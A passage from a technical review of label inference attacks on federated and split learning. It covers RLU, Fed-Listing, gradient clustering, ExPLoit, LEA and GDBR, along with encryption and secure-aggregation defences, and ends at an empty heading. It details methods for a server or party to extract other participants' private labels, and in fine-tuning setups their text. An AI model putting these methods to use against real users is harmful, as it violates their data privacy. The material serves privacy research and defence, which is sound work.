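3. Use the guess to calculate how one step would change the bias. Multiply this change by the sum of the squared average features to get the change in the logits, and shift the means accordingly.
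4. Recompute the wrong-class probabilities and repeat step 3 until the simulated client has taken all its steps.
5. Compare the simulated final probabilities with those of the model the client really returned. If the simulated model favours a class too little, raise that class's count, and lower it if the model favours the class too much. Then simulate again.

Five rounds were enough in the experiments. The average features in step 3 come from dividing the change in the weights by the change in the bias.

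Chen and Vikalo compared RLU with iLRG and with versions of LLG and the method of Geng and colleagues that had the same auxiliary data. The table shows the share of individual labels that each method recovered from untrained networks:

| Images and activation | Batch | Steps | LLG | Geng and colleagues | iLRG | RLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ReLU | 64 | 1 | 98.1% | 98.2% | 97.9% | 100% |
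| CIFAR-10, ReLU | 64 | 10 | 87.5% | 86.6% | 71.7% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100, ReLU | 256 | 1 | 93.2% | 94.3% | 99.2% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100, ReLU | 256 | 10 | 94.8% | 92.9% | 90.2% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-100, SELU | 256 | 1 | 10.4% | 85.5% | 98.2% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100, SELU | 256 | 10 | 1.4% | 84.0% | 68.9% | 90.4% |

LLG's accuracy drops sharply with SELU because that activation can be negative. iLRG is nearly perfect after one step but loses the most accuracy after ten, because it was designed without a way to account for the model changing between steps.

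RLU also did best on trained models, though its accuracy fell there too. After ten local steps, it recovered about 80% of the labels when the global model was 80% accurate. At 90% training accuracy, it recovered 75.6% on SVHN (photos of house numbers), 83.3% on CIFAR-10 and 72.6% on CIFAR-100, and iLRG was 16 to 24 points behind. (The paper's text attributes the three percentages to iLRG, but RLU would then have recovered more than 100% on CIFAR-10.) Chen and Vikalo don't report what an even guess would have scored, so it's hard to tell how much of the remaining accuracy comes from the update.

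Clients in federated learning often have very different mixes of classes, and this hurts the older methods. Chen and Vikalo split CIFAR-10 across ten clients with varying degrees of unevenness. From the most even split to the most uneven, LLG fell from 94.1% to 76.6% and iLRG from 82.0% to 44.9%, while RLU rose slightly, from 93.1% to 96.1%. This fits the two-step example, since a client with a lopsided batch moves the model further from where it started, and of the three methods only RLU simulates that movement.

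RLU doesn't need much auxiliary data. With 5 examples per class instead of 100, its accuracy fell by at most 3.1 points. The ten "epochs" in these tests are only ten steps, because the formulas use one batch in each. The FedAvg example from McMahan and colleagues has 240 steps, and the tests don't show how accurate the simulation would be over that many.

### Momentum and other changes to the training recipe

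Clients often use something other than plain gradient descent, and the weight change is then no longer −η times a plain sum of gradients. Chen and Vikalo worked out the correct sum for several common recipes. With *momentum*, each step also repeats a fraction γ of the previous step, so a gradient from early in the round keeps moving the weights afterwards. In a round of m steps, the gradient of step τ counts

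(1 − γ^(m+1−τ)) / (1 − γ)

times. For ten steps and γ = 0.9, the first gradient counts 6.5 times and the last one once. The update therefore mostly reflects the labels in the first few batches.

FedProx, a variant of FedAvg for clients with very different data, adds a penalty that pulls the client's weights back towards the global model, so early gradients count for less instead of more. Other variants add a correction based on past updates, which the server can subtract because it has those updates. In each case RLU puts the right multiplier into the linear system and proceeds as before.

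Methods that ignore the training recipe can recover far fewer labels. With a strong FedProx penalty on SVHN, LLG recovered 7.9% of the labels and RLU recovered 97.3%. With momentum γ = 0.9 on the same images, iLRG recovered 11.4% and RLU 91.6%. The gap under momentum was much smaller on CIFAR-100, where LLG recovered 86.4% and RLU 88.2%. A server that sets the training recipe knows it and could presumably make similar corrections for the older methods, so these gaps partly reflect RLU's use of the recipe.

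The list of recipes doesn't include Adam, which is probably the most widely used alternative to plain gradient descent. Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of that weight's gradient size. Two classes' biases can therefore change by similar amounts even when one has a much larger gradient, which destroys much of the information the counting identity relies on. Perifanis and Pavlidis used Adam for ordinary federated training but switched to a single plain gradient descent step for the privacy attacks.

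### Learning the relation from simulated clients

An observer can also learn how label counts affect updates from examples instead of using the formula. Nakarmi, Son and colleagues (2026) did this in *Fed-Listing* for clients that train with Adam. The clients hold graphs, such as networks of scientific papers linked by citations, and train a *graph neural network* to classify the papers. The network computes each paper's features partly from the papers it is linked to, which makes a client's features harder to guess from outside.

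The server in their attack has auxiliary data, which is 20% of the original dataset in the main tests. It splits this data among simulated clients evenly, at random, with one class per client, or with some classes missing. It runs complete federated trainings with these clients and records how each client's last layer changes in each of 50 rounds. Because it knows the simulated clients' labels, it can train a small neural network to predict the class shares from the recorded changes. It then applies this network to a real client's updates.

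Nakarmi and colleagues measure the error by adding up the differences between the predicted and true share of each class. Half of this sum is the fraction of the client's examples that the attack puts in the wrong class. The table gives that fraction for three of their datasets, next to a random guess:

| Dataset | Classes | Client's labels | Attack | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 3 | random mix | 5% | 29% |
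| Citeseer | 6 | random mix | 5% | 17% |
| Amazon Computers | 10 | random mix | 11% | 53% |
| PubMed | 3 | one class only | 60% | 47% |
| Citeseer | 6 | one class only | 84% | 81% |
| Amazon Computers | 10 | one class only | 43% | 87% |

The attack is very accurate for clients with a random mix of classes, but for clients with only one class it was worse than guessing on two of these three datasets. Nakarmi and colleagues conclude that their method is especially good for such lopsided clients, but their figures don't support this. The weakness matters because a correct answer reveals the most about a client's labels when the client has only one class. The counting identity has no special trouble with these clients. A learned relation depends on having seen enough similar clients, and the simulation may have contained too few.

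The auxiliary data doesn't have to be real, but real data works better. With artificially generated graphs, the fraction in the wrong class for a random mix rose to 14% on PubMed and 36% on Amazon Computers, which is still better than guessing. Predicting from the last layer alone usually worked better than predicting from the whole network. It also made training the predictor up to 479 times faster, because the last layer has thousands of weights instead of millions.

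These results are all for a server that follows the protocol. Nakarmi and colleagues also ran EC-LDA, an attack in which the server shrinks the global model's weights before sending them to the clients. It recovered the class shares almost perfectly, including those of clients with a single class.

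## Split learning: gradients sent back for each example

In split learning, the platform receives a separate gradient row for each user, so it can try to infer each user's label individually. But each row is a gradient with respect to the platform's activations, with one entry per activation rather than one per class, so the sign of a single entry doesn't reveal the true class. The platform also doesn't normally know the advertiser's upper layers.

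### The cut-layer gradient

Suppose the advertiser's part is only a final linear layer with softmax, so that the cut-layer activations are the features h. Each user's row is then the gradient with respect to the features, Wᵀ(p − y), because a small rise in feature m raises each logit zⱼ by Wⱼₘ times as much. (If the advertiser averages the loss over a batch, it also divides every row by the batch size, which doesn't change the row's direction.) Since y is one-hot, the row is also

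Wᵀp − (the weights of the true class)

In the worked example with weights (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0) and (2, −1, −1), the residual (0.665, −0.755, 0.090) produces the row (−0.575, 0.575, 0.575). This row alone does not reveal that the label is class 2. A platform that knew W could still find the label, because it has h and can compute p. It would subtract the row from Wᵀp = (0.425, 0.575, 0.575) and get (1, 0, 0), the weights of class 2. Without W, it has to compare the rows with each other.

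This is easiest with two classes, the case that Li and colleagues studied. The advertiser's network, which can have any number of layers, produces one logit z, and the sigmoid turns it into a probability p that the user buys. The chain rule gives

row = (p − y) × ∂z/∂h

The label affects only the first factor, a single number between −1 and 1. If the upper network is one linear layer, z = w·h + b, then ∂z/∂h is w for every user. A buyer to whom the classifier gave a probability of 0.1 returns −0.9w, and a non-buyer with the same probability returns +0.1w. With w = (2, −1, 2), which has length 3, a batch of five users might look like this:

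| User | Bought | p | Row the platform receives | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.1 | −0.9w = (−1.8, 0.9, −1.8) | 2.7 |
| B | no | 0.1 | 0.1w = (0.2, −0.1, 0.2) | 0.3 |
| C | no | 0.3 | 0.3w = (0.6, −0.3, 0.6) | 0.9 |
| D | no | 0.5 | 0.5w = (1.0, −0.5, 1.0) | 1.5 |
| E | yes | 0.6 | −0.4w = (−0.8, 0.4, −0.8) | 1.2 |

The platform sees only the last two columns, but the rows of A and E point one way and those of B, C and D point the opposite way, so direction separates the classes perfectly. Length separates them less well because D's row is longer than E's, although the longest row belongs to a buyer.

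### Length and direction in real networks

In a deeper upper network, ∂z/∂h differs from user to user. Li and colleagues built two attacks that work anyway, based on four regularities they observed during training:

1. The classifier is less sure that positive examples are positive than that negative ones are negative. Uninterested people never buy, but interested people buy only some of the time, so p − y is usually larger in size for buyers.
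2. The length of ∂z/∂h is similar for both classes, since the label doesn't enter into it.
3. The factor p − y is negative for positive examples and positive for negative ones.
4. For any two examples, the two vectors ∂z/∂h form an angle of less than 90 degrees.

The first two imply that positive examples tend to have longer rows, and the last two imply that the cosine similarity of two rows is positive if their labels agree and negative if they differ.

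Li and colleagues explain the fourth regularity by noting that common activation functions such as ReLU and the sigmoid never decrease. That explanation is incomplete, because the weights between the layers can be negative. For example, two ReLU units can compute |h₁|, whose derivative is −1 below zero and 1 above it. Trained networks seem to follow the regularity, but it isn't guaranteed.

The researchers measured the attacks by their *leak AUC*. An attack gives each row a score, such as its length, and the leak AUC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. A value of 0.5 means that the score is useless, and 1 means that every positive example scores above every negative one. In the table, the two buyers and three non-buyers form six pairs, and the buyer has the longer row in five, so the leak AUC of the length is 5/6, or 0.83. Computing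 the leak AUC doesn't require a cut-off, but a platform would have to choose one to get actual labels from the lengths.

They tested the attacks on three datasets:

- **Criteo**, a large set of advertising records. The platform held the first three layers of a six-layer network. At checkpoints over the first 500 training steps, the leak AUC was always above 0.9 for the length and 1 for the direction.
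- **ISIC**, photographs of skin lesions, some of them cancerous. The cut came after the fourth of six convolutional layers. Both leak AUCs stayed at about 1 throughout training.
- **Avazu**, another advertising dataset, where they describe the results as highly similar.

The platform also continues the backward pass through its own layers, and on ISIC the gradients at its first layer still leaked the labels.

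### What the platform has to know

The length attack requires only that positive examples tend to have longer rows. It can work even when the classes are equally common, although Kariyappa and Qureshi say that one class must be much rarer than the other. In a small example from Li and colleagues, half of all users are buyers, and a tenth of the non-buyers look exactly like buyers. The best possible classifier gives buyers and their look-alikes a 10/11 probability of being buyers and recognises the other non-buyers with certainty. Each buyer then has a residual of size 1/11, and 90% of the non-buyers have a residual of zero, so the length has a leak AUC of 0.9. But the longest rows, with a residual of 10/11, all belong to look-alikes who didn't buy. Class imbalance makes the attack work better because it usually makes the classifier less confident about the rare class. If the classifier is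 equally uncertain about both classes, the length reveals nothing.

The direction attack sorts the rows into two groups, and the platform then has to decide which group is which. Class imbalance helps with this step. If the platform knows that buyers are the minority, it can label the smaller group "bought" without knowing the exact proportion. If the classes are equally common, the attack still separates the groups, but the platform needs other information to label them, such as one known buyer. In their experiments, Li and colleagues gave the attacker the true gradient of one positive example from each batch, so that they could test defences such as Marvell, their method of adding noise, against a worst case. A real platform would have to compare the sizes of the groups, and would label them wrongly in any batch where buyers outnumbered the others.

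### When the outputs are simply summed

Some vertical systems have no upper network. Each party runs its own complete network and produces one logit per class. The label holder adds up the parties' logits, applies softmax, computes the loss and sends each party the gradient with respect to its logits. Because the logits are summed, every party receives the same row for a given example, the residual p − y, whose only negative entry is at the true class.

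Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Label Inference Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning*, tested this on six datasets, including one with 100 classes, and recovered every training label. Giving some classes more weight in the loss makes no difference, because it multiplies the row by a positive number. (They write the returned gradient with a softmax over the attacker's own logits, although it should be over the sum. The signs are the same either way.)

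The gradient row can reveal more than the label. Suppose the attacker's logits for an example are (2, 1, 0), the other party's are (−1, 2, 0) and class 2 is true. The sum is (1, 3, 0), the prediction is (0.114, 0.844, 0.042) and each party receives the gradient (0.114, −0.156, 0.042). The attacker reads the label from the negative entry, adds 1 to that entry to recover the prediction, takes logarithms and subtracts its own logits. The result is (−1, 2, 0) with the same constant added to every entry, so the attacker also learns what the other party's data contributed to the prediction.

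The attack works only on training examples, because the label holder returns no gradients once training is over.

### More than two classes

With several classes and an upper network that the platform doesn't know, the rows still form groups, though no longer two opposite ones. Early in training the classifier makes about the same prediction p for every example, so Wᵀp is about the same vector each time. Each row is that vector minus the weights of the true class, so examples of the same class have nearly identical rows.

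Liu and Lyu (2022), in *Clustering Label Inference Attack against Practical Split Learning*, used this to attack classifiers with up to 100 classes. The platform scales every row to length 1, runs the standard k-means algorithm to sort the rows into as many clusters as there are classes, and names the clusters with one labelled example per class. Here is the share of training labels it got right with the cut in two positions:

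| Dataset | Classes | Cut at the last layer | Cut after the first layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 100% | 99.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 100% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 100% | 74.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 100% | 22.1% |
| Dogs vs. Cats | 2 | 100% | 99.0% |
| Cancer tissue | 2 | 100% | 96.4% |

Even the 22.1% is more than twenty times the accuracy of random guessing. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 also dropped to about 75% when the parties trained on one example at a time, because the weights then change more erratically between rows.

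Liu and Lyu justify the clustering by treating the cosine similarity of two rows as if it equaled the cosine similarity of the two residuals. This ignores W, which can change the angles. In the worked example, the row would be (−0.575, 0.575, 0.575) if class 2 were true and (−1.575, 1.575, 1.575) if class 3 were. These point in the same direction because the weights of class 3 equal twice the weights of class 2 minus the weights of class 1. Real classifiers have far more features, and such a coincidence is unlikely at the last layer.

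*A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) divides attacks into three kinds. The first, which includes clustering, measures properties of the gradients directly. The second searches for labels that would produce the observed gradients, and the third trains a model to infer the labels. Searching is harder in split learning than in federated learning because the attacker also has to guess the upper network. UnSplit, an early attempt at searching, fitted a stand-in upper network and the labels together, and it worked only if the real upper network had a single layer.

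Kariyappa and Qureshi (2021), in *ExPLoit*, improved the search by adding more conditions. Their attacker also starts with a random stand-in network and a random soft label for each example. It then adjusts both until four things hold:

- The stand-in produces the gradients that the label holder really sent.
- The labels have the right overall proportions, which the attacker must know.
- Each label is close to one-hot.
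- The stand-in predicts the labels well.

The attacker can't check its accuracy, so it repeats the search with up to 500 different settings and keeps the result that matches the gradients best. With two fully connected layers on the label holder's side, this grouped 99.96% of CIFAR-10 examples and 94.38% of CIFAR-100 examples correctly. UnSplit got 10.99% on CIFAR-10, about the same as guessing. These figures assume the best possible assignment of classes to groups, and the attacker still has to find out which class each group represents.

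The attack weakens when the label holder has more of the network. On CIFAR-100, the attack's accuracy fell to 65.74% with a larger upper network that contained a type of layer the stand-in didn't have. The attack works better late in training because a fixed stand-in can't imitate a network that is still changing quickly. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 30.65% after the first pass over the data and 94.4% after the tenth. Liu and Lyu found the opposite for clustering and recommend doing it early, before the gradients shrink.

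### Language models

The same pattern appears when the parties fine-tune a large pretrained model. *Label Privacy in Split Learning for Large Models with Parameter-Efficient Training* (2024) describes training the language model DeBERTa to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The returned gradients formed two clusters, one for each label, so clustering them reveals every label once the other party knows which cluster is positive. The activations started out mixed and separated gradually, because the gradients push the two classes apart at every step. A label holder that hid the gradients but let the other party keep the trained activations would therefore still leak the labels.

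*Gradient Mirage* (Miao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) studies next-word prediction, where giving the server the labels would mean giving it the text, in a setup like the U-shaped network of Vepakomma and colleagues. The client returns a gradient for every token position of every text. The gradients for one text don't depend on the other texts in the batch, apart from a common factor for the number of tokens. The server knows that number because it needs to know which positions are padding.

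The server doesn't have the client's current last layers, but it usually has the public pretrained model that the client started from, so it can use those weights as a stand-in and search for the tokens whose gradients match. If the client keeps only the output layer, the server can use the formula for the cut-layer gradient. It computes Wᵀp at each position, subtracts the returned row (after undoing the common factor) and looks for the token whose weights are closest to the result. With the exact weights, this would identify the token. Fine-tuning makes the stand-in less accurate, but it probably changes the weights only a little in the first few steps. If the client also keeps some attention layers, each row depends on the labels at later positions too, so the server has to search for the labels at all positions together.

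### Labels from the trained lower network

Fu and colleagues also proposed two attacks that don't analyse the gradients. Training adjusts the attacker's lower network so that its outputs help predict the labels, and the attacker keeps this network. In the passive attack, the attacker adds new layers on top and trains the result with a few labelled examples and its own unlabelled data. It can then guess the label of anyone whose features it has, including people not in the training data.

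In one experiment, each party held one half of every CIFAR-10 picture. With 40 labelled examples, the attacker correctly inferred 80.2% of the 50,000 training labels and 63.0% of the labels on new pictures. With ten labelled examples, it inferred 65.5% of the training labels, while the same procedure with an untrained lower network got 11.6%, barely above chance.

The *active* attack violates the honest-but-curious assumption. The attacker enlarges its own training steps, so its features become useful sooner and the upper network comes to rely on them more. This raised the attack's accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training labels from 80.2% to 84.8%, and it was hard to notice because the joint model's accuracy dropped by only 1.4 points. On Criteo, the attack's accuracy rose from 68.3% to 68.8%. More participants weaken the attack because each has fewer features. On a set of breast tissue images,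 its F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) stayed above 0.70 with up to eight participants and fell to about 0.6 with ten.

### Trying every way to name the clusters

An attacker without any labelled examples can still group its own data. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *LEA*, use the gradients only to work out which group belongs to which class. Their label enumeration attack goes like this:

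1. The attacker sorts its own records into n clusters, one per class, with an ordinary clustering method.
2. It lists all possible ways to assign the n labels to the clusters.
3. For each assignment, it copies its lower network, adds a made-up top layer if the label holder has one, and computes the gradient of the first training round.
4. It compares these gradients with the one from the real first round and keeps the assignment with the highest cosine similarity.
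5. It trains that copy to completion and uses it to predict labels.

On a two-class breast cancer dataset with a neural network, the right assignment had a similarity of 0.871 and the wrong one −0.695. With ten classes there are 3,628,800 assignments, which Jiang and colleagues estimate would take about three years to test. They reduce the number to 190 by matching two clusters at a time, which took 82 minutes.

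On handwritten digits, with the attacker holding 18 of the 28 rows of pixels, the attack correctly predicted 94.0% of labels when the parties summed their outputs and 82.8% when the label holder had an upper network. Most of this accuracy came from clustering, which was 88.7% accurate before any gradient arrived. On a credit dataset the attack scored between 81.2% and 94.0%, but one class is ten times as common as the other, so always guessing the common class would score about 91%. Jiang and colleagues report large gains over the passive attack of Fu and colleagues, but they ran that attack without the labelled examples it depends on.

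When there is an upper network, the attack requires all of that network's initial weights to be positive, and the attacker must know this. Standard initialisation uses weights of both signs. With two classes, one linear upper layer and a separate row for each example, an attacker who knew that every entry of w was positive would not need the enumeration, because the row (p − y)w would be negative exactly for the positive examples. The attack is more useful when the attacker sees only a gradient averaged over a batch. A label holder can block the naming step by secretly swapping the class names, unless the attacker has labelled examples or knows that the classes differ in size.

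### Gradients or learned features

Liu and colleagues argue that lower networks learn general features of the data and the upper network learns the labels. In their view, attacks on the lower network succeed mostly because the data already falls into groups that match the labels, as pictures of handwritten digits do, and leakage during training has little to do with it.

To test this, they kept the data and changed the task, for instance by training the joint model to tell whether a digit was odd or even. The joint model learned the new tasks about as well as the old ones, but the attack scores fell sharply. On digits, the passive attack's score dropped from 93.9% to 18.7%.

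That drop is misleading, though. To compare tasks with different numbers of classes, Liu and colleagues divided each accuracy by that of random guessing and multiplied by 10%, the guessing rate for ten digits. On this scale, even a perfect attack on a two-class task scores only 20%. A score of 18.7% means that the attacker got about 93% of the odd-or-even labels right, almost the same as on the original digits. The accuracy of clustering the activations likewise went from 85.5% to about 85%. Some of the other drops are real. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos, clustering was twice as accurate as guessing on the original task and about as accurate as guessing on the new ones.

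Their proof that each layer's output contains more information about the label than the layer below it is also flawed, because it treats the label as something the last layer produces. The label exists beforehand, and each layer computes its output from the one below, so within one party's network a higher layer can't contain more information about the label than a lower one. Higher layers can make that information easier to extract, which is probably what their measurements show.

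The main point still seems partly right. Jiang and colleagues cite a method that clusters CIFAR-10 pictures with 79% accuracy without labels, close to the passive attack's 80.2%, although that attack had only half of each picture. So the high accuracy of an attack on learned features doesn't prove that training leaked anything. A fair test would compare it with the best guess the attacker could make from its own data.

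This criticism doesn't apply to the residual, which follows whatever labels the parties train on, however unnatural the classes are. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues report that the sign attack on logit gradients was "virtually unaffected" in their experiments. Fu and colleagues' results on 100 classes contradict Liu and colleagues' claim that this attack is generally limited to two classes.

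They are much more sceptical about clustering cut-layer gradients. In their tests it did very poorly even on handwritten digits with two parties, sometimes worse than guessing. Liu and Lyu reached 99.9% on the same digits with the cut after the first layer. The formula supports Liu and Lyu's result, at least for a cut near the output early in training, when the rows of different classes have to differ. The poor results may come from details such as how the clustering starts, since Liu and Lyu begin it from one labelled example per class.

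The disagreement affects where to put the cut. Liu and colleagues recommend giving the label holder more of the layers. On SVHN, moving the cut from the second-last layer to the fifth-last reduced the accuracy of clustering the activations from 73.0% to 20.5% and of the passive attack from 83.9% to 64.5%. The joint model lost no accuracy, but the label holder then receives activations closer to the other party's raw data. An early cut protects less against attacks on the gradients. Li and colleagues could still separate the two classes at the platform's first layer, and Liu and Lyu found that cutting after the first layer prevented accurate clustering only on the two CIFAR datasets.

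## Encrypting the last layer and summing clients' updates

Most of the federated attacks described so far start from one client's last-layer gradient. Clients can hide this gradient from the server by encrypting all or part of their updates, or by using secure aggregation, which shows the server only the sum of many clients' updates.

### Encrypting the whole update

*Homomorphic encryption* lets a server add numbers it can't read. The clients hold a secret key and encrypt their updates before uploading them. The server adds the encrypted updates, and the clients decrypt the total to get the new model. The server never sees a gradient from any layer, so it can't run the label attacks.

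Encryption makes updates much larger. *FedML-HE* (Jin, Yao and colleagues, 2023) used CKKS, a scheme for approximate arithmetic that packs thousands of numbers into one encrypted block. An update for the image network ResNet-50 grew from 98 MB to 1.58 GB, and processing a round for three clients took 47 seconds instead of 5. For the language model Llama 2, the update grew from 13.5 GB to 417 GB.

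Encryption also takes clients time. Saengtong, Sinthong and Rattanavipanon timed a client with a model of 6.6 million weights in *Exploring CKKS Parameter Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Learning* (2026). Each round, the client spent 1.3 seconds training and 7.5 seconds encrypting and decrypting. With a model of 30,000 weights, encryption took less than 2% of the client's time. The models were as accurate as unencrypted ones if CKKS kept enough digits, but the coarsest setting ruined them. The server also needed up to 17 seconds to add up encrypted updates for ResNet-18 in tests for *Encryption-Compatible Clustered Federated Learning via Distributed Expectation-Maximization over Metadata* (2026).

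In the simplest setup, every client has the same key. Jin and colleagues point out that the server and a single client could then work together to decrypt everyone's updates. *Threshold* encryption avoids this by splitting the key, so that several clients have to cooperate to decrypt anything.

### Encrypting only the output layer

Jin and colleagues encrypt only the most revealing weights to save time and bandwidth. Clients measure how strongly each weight's gradient responds to a change in the true label, then combine these measurements under encryption to agree on one list of positions to encrypt. For a vision transformer, encrypting 10% of the weights produced an 844 MB update, compared with 5.35 GB for full encryption and 330 MB for no encryption.

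The output layer is an obvious candidate for encryption because its gradient contains the residual directly and the layer is usually small. In ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes, it holds about 2 million of the 25.6 million weights. In the setup of Jin and colleagues, one encrypted block holds 4,096 numbers and takes 266 KB, so encrypting this layer would take about 130 MB. With ten classes, encrypting it would take less than 2 MB.

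Zhang and Chow overstate slightly when they say that recent designs converge on encrypting the output layer. Jin and colleagues recommend encrypting the most sensitive 30% of the weights as well as the first and last layers, and *SelectiveShield* (2025) proposes encrypting the critical weights and adding noise to the others. Encrypting only the output layer adds the least overhead, and it tests whether the label can be read from the rest of the update.

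Most tests of partial encryption have examined how well it protects inputs rather than labels. In *Evaluating Selective Encryption Against Gradient Inversion Attacks*, Gu, Yao and colleagues (2025) assume that the attacker already knows the labels. They recommend encrypting the largest entries of the gradient. Encrypting the largest 1% to 40%, depending on the model and the attack, prevented most reconstruction of images and text.

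If a client picks the positions to encrypt from its own gradient, the positions alone could reveal the label, because Gu and colleagues assume that an attacker can tell which entries are encrypted. In the output layer's gradient for a single example, the true class has the largest row, so most of the encrypted entries in that layer will probably lie in that row. A list that all clients share, like that of Jin and colleagues, avoids this problem.

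### GDBR: the residual one layer down

Zhang and Chow's attack, GDBR, recovers label counts without the output layer's gradient. Backpropagation multiplies the residual by the output layer's weights before passing it to the layer below. A server that knows those weights can undo the multiplication.

Take the earlier example with features (1, 0, 2), but change the weights of class 3 to (2, 0, −1). The logits are still (2, 1, 0) and the residual is still (0.665, −0.755, 0.090). The gradient with respect to the three features is then

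- feature 1: −0.755 + 2 × 0.090 = −0.575
- feature 2: 0.665
- feature 3: 0.665 − 0.090 = 0.575

The server sees only the results on the right, but it has three equations for three unknowns. The second gives the residual of class 1 as 0.665. The third then gives 0.090 for class 3, and the first gives −0.755 for class 2, the true class. In matrix form, the solution is

p − y = (WWᵀ)⁻¹W × (gradient with respect to the features)

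This works only if no class's weights are a combination of the other classes' weights. (The original weights of class 3 were such a combination, which is why the example needed a change.) The layer must therefore have at least as many features as classes. Image classifiers usually do, but Gboard's next-word model and most other language models don't. (Their lower layers reveal the text anyway.)

The server doesn't receive the gradient with respect to the features either. It receives the gradient of the weights in the layer below, whose outputs are the features. For each feature, multiplying that layer's weights by their gradients and adding up the products gives the feature's value times the gradient with respect to it. Dividing by the feature's value gives what the server needs, provided the value isn't zero. The full attack goes like this:

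1. Run auxiliary data through the model to estimate the typical feature values and the typical prediction.
2. Divide out the typical features to get the average gradient with respect to the features.
3. Undo the multiplication by the output layer's weights to get the average residual. If several encrypted layers lie in between, do this for each of them.
4. Put the typical prediction and the average residual into the counting identity.
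5. Adjust the results to the nearest whole numbers that add up to the batch size.

For a single example, the server has to guess only the features and the prediction. For a batch, GDBR also assumes that all examples have similar features and similar predictions, so that one typical value of each can be used for the whole batch. Zhang and Chow checked this assumption on ResNet18 with 100 classes, and the average probability of each class they plotted was close to 0.01. An untrained classifier gives each class about this probability, so the assumption may fail for a trained one.

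Their accuracy score is stricter than the share of correct labels. It divides the correct labels by the total of correct, missed and wrongly added ones, so 57 correct labels out of 64 score about 80%. The table shows this score for batches of 64:

| Images | Network | Random batch | Batch with one class | Random batch, noise as auxiliary data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet | 80.7% | 86.3% | 83% |
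| SVHN | AlexNet | 85.6% | 81.7% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG11 | 84.1% | 89.6% | 85% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | 89.8% | 94.3% | 85% |
| ImageNet | ResNet50 | 95.2% | 98.8% | 92% |

The results on random ten-class batches are less impressive than they look, because guessing an even spread of labels would score about 74% if the batches were drawn evenly from all ten classes. The single-class batches are much better evidence, because the same guess would score only about 5% on them.

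GDBR did worse on a small vision transformer, scoring between 54% and 70% with real auxiliary images. Guessing that a batch of 128 is split evenly among ten classes would score about 81%. Without details of the class mix, it's hard to say how much the transformer leaked. Taking several local training steps also weakened the attack on some networks. After four steps, GDBR scored 62% to 66% on MNIST but 10% to 26% on SVHN. Zhang and Chow report that GDBR beat LLG and the method of Geng and colleagues, but they gave those two methods scrambled copies of the last-layer gradient.

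### What the server has to know and change

GDBR needs the output layer's weights. The server has them in the first round because it initialises the model, but from then on the clients send it only encrypted updates for that layer. Zhang and Chow therefore say the attack is feasible primarily at the start of training. If the learning rate is small, the old weights might stay close enough to the current ones for the attack to work for a few more rounds, though Zhang and Chow don't test this.

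Clients could close this gap by choosing the initial output layer among themselves. In FedPer, one of the schemes Saengtong and colleagues tested, each client keeps its own output layer and never uploads it. GDBR as published would then lack the weights it needs.

The attack also changes the model. Many convolutional networks end with a pooling layer that averages each feature map into one number. This layer has no weights, so the server gets no gradient from it. Zhang and Chow replace it with a trainable layer that still produces one number per map. They also initialize the classification layers with positive weights so that none of the estimated features is zero.

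They call the server "semi-honest" in one place and "malicious" in another. *Advancing Practical Homomorphic Encryption for Federated Learning* (2025) defines a semi-honest server as one that follows the protocol and can't modify the architecture to help an attack. By that definition, "semi-honest" doesn't fit the results on networks with a replaced pooling layer, because the server picks the new layer in order to read the labels. This is true even if the server always picks the architecture and a client has no reason to find the new layer suspicious.

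The description fits ordinary fully connected networks better, since they need no replacement. On a six-layer one, GDBR worked only slightly worse with standard initial weights than with positive ones. So an honest-but-curious server can get the residual through an earlier layer, at least in the first round, but the high scores for ResNets apply to a server that prepared the model.

### What the sum reveals

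Secure aggregation lets the server read every layer, but only summed over clients. In a common version, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose two clients have bias gradients of 0.3 and −0.5 and agree on 7.2. They upload 7.5 and −7.7, which reveal nothing individually but add up to the correct total, −0.2. Jin and colleagues rate secure aggregation's overhead as lower than that of homomorphic encryption, but the protocol needs extra rounds of messages and has trouble when clients drop out.

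Secure aggregation guarantees that the server can learn nothing from the masked updates about individual updates beyond their sum, as Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022) state in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* This holds even if some clients share their data with the server, up to half of them in many protocols.

But the counting identity is a statement about averages, and it holds for the sum too. If 100 clients each compute a gradient from 8 examples, then

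total count of class i = 800 × (average prediction for i − average bias gradient for i)

where both averages run over all 800 examples. Suppose an untrained classifier with four classes gives each class a probability of 0.25, and the average bias gradient is (−0.05, 0.10, −0.02, −0.03). The clients then have 240, 120, 216 and 224 examples of the four classes. The server learns about 800 labels together, but not whose they are.

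Summing the updates protects individual clients well if the classes are mixed, but badly if nearly all the clients have the same label, since the server can then guess each client's label from the total. *Eavesdrop the Composition Proportion of Training Labels in Federated Learning* (2019) already assumed a server that sees only aggregated updates, and used them to estimate how many clients hold a given label.

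As with any large batch, exact counts are hard to get, because here an error of 0.01 in the average prediction shifts a count by 8. In *Breaking Secure Aggregation*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2024) applied two existing methods, LLG and iLRG, to the sum of five clients' gradients, each from 1,024 pictures. LLG never scored above 9.3%. iLRG scored 2% on MNIST, 24.5% on CIFAR-10 and 98.5% on ImageNet. The score seems to credit a class only if its count is exactly right, which would explain how LLG got 0% on a task with two classes. If so, with ten classes and 5,120 pictures, a count of 520 instead of 512 would be marked wrong, although the server would know the proportions quite well. Exact counts are easier on ImageNet, which has about five pictures per class in such a sum.

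Elkordy and colleagues found that the information the sum reveals about one client shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of clients, if all clients draw their data from the same distribution. The leak grows with the number of training rounds. With 20 clients training an image classifier on CIFAR-10, it was below 5% of the information in a client's batch. That small percentage could still include the batch's labels, because one of ten labels takes little more than three bits, while a picture takes thousands.

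### A server that sends different models

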